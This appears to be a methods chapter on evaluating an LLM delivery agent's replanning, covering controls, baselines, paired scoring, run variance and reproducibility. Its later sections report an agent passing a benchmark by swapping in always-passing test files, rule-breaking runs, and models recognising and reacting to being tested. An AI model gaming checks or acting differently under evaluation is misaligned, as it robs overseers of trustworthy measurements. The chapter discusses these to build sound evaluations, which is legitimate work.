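### Adding a control and simple baselines

The delivery test has to interrupt a plan that is under way, which the grid rotations of Arghal and colleagues did not do, and it also needs a matched control. In the control, a closed exit appears at the same stage of the trip, but on a side street the agent didn't plan to use. The customer also lives further along the route, so the planned trip is as long as the detour would have been. The agent knows this address from the start, so its plan still works.

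Simple programs should attempt the same deliveries as the LLM agent. The table gives invented results for four such programs and the agent, as the number of deliveries completed out of 100.

| Driver | Unchanged | Control | Route closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Route replayer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Greedy walker | 63 | 58 | 17 |
| Replanner told of the closure in advance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
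| LLM agent | 80 | 74 | 60 |

If the route replayer completed any deliveries with its route closed, some closures would have missed the route. If the fully informed replanner failed any, those tasks would be impossible or their limits too tight. The greedy walker shows how far an agent can get without using the map. Given that baseline, a score of 20 in the last column would have been little evidence for the claim, and the actual score of 60 is stronger evidence.

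Including the program that does nothing matters when giving up is sometimes the right answer. In the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the tasks were impossible by design, and an agent passed them if it left the bookings unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that a program returning empty responses therefore scored 38%, beating an agent based on GPT-4o. If a delivery test includes customers who can't be reached, it should require the agent to report which closure cut them off. Otherwise, an agent that gives up at every closed street will pass the tasks involving those customers.

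The experimenter should also vary the length of the detour, for example by choosing closures that add two, four or eight blocks to the trip. If the agent replans well but sometimes makes a wrong move, its success rate should fall gradually as the detours get longer, as it does on control trips of the same length. A sharp fall at the shortest detour suggests that the change itself is the problem. If closures happen at random, the agent won't encounter one on every trip, so the results should include the number of trips on which it did.

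### Scoring the paired deliveries

Every delivery has an unchanged version and a version with the route closed, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the agent's results are as follows.

| | Delivered with route closed | Failed with route closed |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered in unchanged town | 56 | 24 |
| Failed in unchanged town | 4 | 16 |

The agent succeeds in 56 + 24, or 80%, of the unchanged towns and in 56 + 4, or 60%, of the changed ones. Its recovery rate is 56/80, or 70%. Xu and colleagues instead divide the drop in the score by the original score, which here gives a loss of 20/80, or 25%. The recovery rate implies a loss of 30%, because it leaves out the four deliveries that succeeded only after the closure. The agent may have succeeded in those four by luck, or the closure may have blocked a wrong turn it would otherwise have taken. Publishing all four counts lets readers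 calculate either measure.

McNemar's test asks whether the difference between the two success rates could easily be chance. It uses only the 28 deliveries with different outcomes in the two towns. If the closure made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The actual split is 24 to 4, so the usual formula gives

χ² = (24 − 4)² / (24 + 4) = 14.3

The exact version of the test calculates the probability directly from coin tosses, giving about 0.0002 for a split at least this uneven in either direction. The two versions can disagree in close cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) includes a comparison of two models in which the formula gives a probability of 0.049 and the exact test 0.054, on opposite sides of the customary threshold of 0.05. Experimenters should choose a version before they see the results.

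The size of the drop is also uncertain. With these counts, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 30 percentage points. Halving its width would take about 400 deliveries.

McNemar's test shows that the closures lowered success, but not that the agent replans badly. That question needs the control, in which the agent completes 74% of its deliveries:

80 − 74 = 6 points lost to the longer trip and the distraction

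74 − 60 = 14 points lost to the invalid route

So 14 of the 20 lost points are due to the invalidated plan, assuming the two effects add up. If replanning is harder on a long trip than on a short one, part of the loss comes from the combination, and the subtraction can't separate that part.

The 14-point difference should be tested separately. Suppose 18 deliveries succeeded only in the control and 4 succeeded only with the route closed. The exact p-value is then about 0.004, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 23 points. Most of the loss probably comes from the invalid plan, but "14 of 20" is a much less precise estimate than it sounds.

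### Measuring how the agent recovered

Two agents can both deliver the parcel when one turns round at once and the other wanders for half an hour. Extra path cost measures the difference. If *c* is the distance the agent drives after discovering the closure and *c\** is the shortest possible distance from there,

extra path cost = (c − c\*) / c\*

In the small town, an agent that discovers at C that the way to G is closed has to drive at least five blocks. If it drives eight, it has driven 60% farther than necessary.

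Zhu and colleagues use a related score that also covers failures. A successful run scores 1 − c\*/c, counting tool calls instead of blocks, and a failed run scores 1. The eight-block trip would score 0.375. Their average counts runs that never reach the fault as zero, so it can understate how often agents fail to recover. If 40 of 100 runs fail before reaching the fault and the other 60 fail after it, the average is 0.6, although no run recovered. Averaging only the runs that reached the fault would give 1.

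Leaving out failures has the opposite problem, because an agent that completes only the easiest detours may have a lower path cost than one that also completes hard ones. It is therefore best to compare path costs on deliveries that both agents completed and to report failures separately.

Time to notice is the number of moves between the first sign of the closure and the agent's first response to it, which may be a remark in its written reasoning or a departure from its route. Both are worth recording, because an agent may change course without mentioning the closure, or mention it and carry on. Some agents never respond, and dropping their runs would make the average time too short, so it is better to report the median and the share that never responded. Asking the agent to name the moment of change, as Warrier and colleagues did, is a more direct measure, but it also tells the agent to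 look for a change.

Counting how often the agent retries the blocked route helps show whether it failed to notice the closure or failed to give up its old plan. One retry can be reasonable if the simulator reports only that the van didn't move, since the problem might be temporary. Five retries after a message that the street is closed all week are harder to justify. An agent that stops retrying but still doesn't arrive may be unable to find another route.

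### Running each delivery more than once

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may complete a delivery on one attempt and fail it on the next. This lowers the recovery rate even when nothing has changed. Suppose an agent always completes 60 of the 100 deliveries and completes each of the other 40 half the time. It averages 80 successes. If it repeats all the deliveries in the same towns, it will succeed both times on about 70, which gives a recovery rate of 70/80, or 87.5%. This agent's recovery rate in changed towns should therefore be compared with 87.5%, not 100%.

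*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs on 500 software-repair tasks. It tested 12 combinations of model, agent software and randomness setting, running each ten times. The gap between the best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times.

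Runs still varied with the randomness set to zero. In one case, two runs of the same model matched for the first 93 tokens. One then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and succeeded.

Two runs can therefore differ before the van reaches the closed street. If the simulator can save its state, the experimenter can run the agent to the junction just before the closure, then continue several times from that point, with the street open in some continuations and closed in others. Earlier differences then can't affect the comparison. The longer control trips still have to start from the beginning.

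How many runs a test needs depends on the difference it should detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual threshold, when scores vary from run to run with standard deviation σ, each version needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / d²

Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points on their 500 tasks, so detecting a two-point difference would take nine runs of each version. With only 100 tasks, the standard deviation would be about 3.4 points, all else being equal, and detecting a five-point difference would take about eight runs of each version.

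Results on some tasks vary much more between runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, running each of six agent-model pairs 52 times. If they had compared only three runs of each, the weaker pair would have come out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

Five runs of 100 deliveries give 500 results but still cover only 100 towns, so it would be wrong to treat all 500 as separate evidence in McNemar's test. A simple solution is to average the runs of each delivery in each version and compare the 100 pairs of averages. Another is a mixed model, a regression that estimates the variation between tasks and between runs together. NIST, the US standards institute, reports from tests of 22 language models that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely.

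### How the results can mislead

Even with a good control, a score can reflect something other than replanning. The table lists common problems and the signs that reveal them.

| Problem | How it shows | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The changed task is longer | success falls as much on control trips of the same length | match the lengths |
| The change introduces unfamiliar wording | success also falls when the new words appear in an unchanged task | use the same wording in every version |
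| The test items have leaked | the agent avoids the closed street before it could know about it, or does better on published towns than on new ones | generate new towns for each test |
| The error message gives away the answer | success falls when the message no longer names an open street | state only that the street is closed |
| A retry passes for replanning | the agent gets through by trying the same street again | make the closure permanent and require a different route |

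It also helps to vary the wording by using the same map with different subjects, as Momennejad and colleagues did with rooms, people and objects. If an agent can plan around a closed street but not a broken link between two people, its ability may depend on familiar language.

They also checked for leaks by giving GPT-4 a reference to a figure in one of the original human studies and asking it to explain the experiment and draw the map, which it couldn't do. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can learn a puzzle's answer without remembering where the puzzle was published. NAAIMES warns that training on a benchmark's format alone can raise scores, so new towns in an old format may not be enough.

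An agent may also find answers during the test, such as a list of closures in simulator files it can read. Zhu, Jin and colleagues showed that an agent could get 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, by replacing the test files with ones that always pass. Even a few such cases can distort a comparison. In the flight-delay experiment, only 10 of 312 runs broke the rules about data, but they included the seven highest scores. NIST recommends closing loopholes in the tasks and reviewing transcripts for cheating. It had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it had language models review them, using a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark.

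### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. In a detour test, it might suspect a trap, check every exit and do better than it would in real use. It might also decide the van isn't real and take less care.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from ordinary use. The score is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. Among the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models tested, the newest from each company did best.

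These figures show that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they think about it while working. Being asked may also make a model more suspicious, and nobody has checked whether the models answer honestly. Their judgments can also depend on which model produced the session. When researchers had models judge real coding sessions, every judge rated those produced by Claude models as less test-like than those by GPT or Gemini models. To reduce this bias, the researchers recommend comparing a model's transcripts with real ones from the same model family.

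Reading an agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested isn't enough to tell whether it recognizes the test. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, an earlier study found that models without written reasoning made such remarks less than 1% of the time, though their behavior did not clearly suggest they were unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes on the internal activations of six models could separate test prompts from real ones in every model, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. The probes may partly be detecting the style of the prompts, so this result needs the same kinds of controls as other probe results.

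For the delivery test, it matters most whether the closed-route version looks more like a test than the control does. If an agent recognises both as tests equally often and reacts in the same way, subtracting one score from the other will cancel much of the effect of that recognition. If it recognises the closed-route version more often, part of the 14-point difference could be a reaction to being tested. To check, the experimenter can cut off transcripts of both versions just after the closed exit appears, show them to a fresh copy of the model, and ask whether they come from a test.

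It also helps to run the same towns in a more realistic form, with ordinary street names, several parcels and routine messages from a dispatcher. If scores on the realistic and bare versions differ widely, that is a reason not to apply the results to real deliveries, although the extra detail could also lower scores by making the task longer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing a test's recognition score beside its results.

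### When to record activations

The agent's actions are enough to test whether it reaches its customers. Activations can help show why it fails, for example whether it has lost track of the van's position or knows the position but chooses a bad route. Activations are available only for models whose weights the experimenter can run.

The large taxi model computes 76,800 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, saving them all would take about 1.5 gigabytes for a transcript of 10,000 tokens and about 460 gigabytes for one run of all three versions of the 100 deliveries. The most important moments to save are before the first move, just before the closure appears, just after the agent sees it, and just before the next move. Saving the same moments in the unchanged and control versions makes it possible to see which differences are specific to an invalid route.

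Often the experimenter can save the exact tokens and the model's weights instead of the activations, then rerun the model on those tokens later to get almost the same activations. Causal interventions need more preparation. An edit can change the agent's next move and everything after it, so the simulator must be able to restart from the moment of the edit.

The experimenter should train probes on ordinary deliveries that are separate from the test trips. Otherwise, a probe may learn to recognise the closed-route version, since that version differs from the others in several ways. The experimenter should also choose the probe and its controls before comparing successful and failed detours.

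### What others need to repeat the test

A language model works inside a program that decides what text it sees, which tools it can use and when it stops. Changing this program can change the score as much as changing the model, so a report should give the exact version of both, with all prompts, randomness settings and limits. A company may update a hosted model without changing the model's name. Mixing the three versions of each delivery throughout the test period, instead of running all the unchanged ones first, keeps such an update from looking like an effect of the closures.

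Others will also need the simulator, the rule for choosing closures, the shortest detour for each task, the results of the simple programs and the outcome of every run. Complete transcripts let them check whether an agent replanned, retried or found a loophole. NIST recommends sharing transcripts or details of the configuration, but suggests giving out solutions only on request to keep them out of training data. If the towns are generated, the experimenter can publish the generator and the towns already used, but withhold the random seeds for the next test.

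The report should list every task or run that the experimenter left out and give the reason. Xu and colleagues used 25 of the 79 tasks in their software benchmark because the others did not finish all the required runs within the computing budget. They disclose this and compare only matching pairs, so the drop they measured is valid for those 25 tasks. But the drop on the full set could be different if the tasks that finished tended to be shorter.
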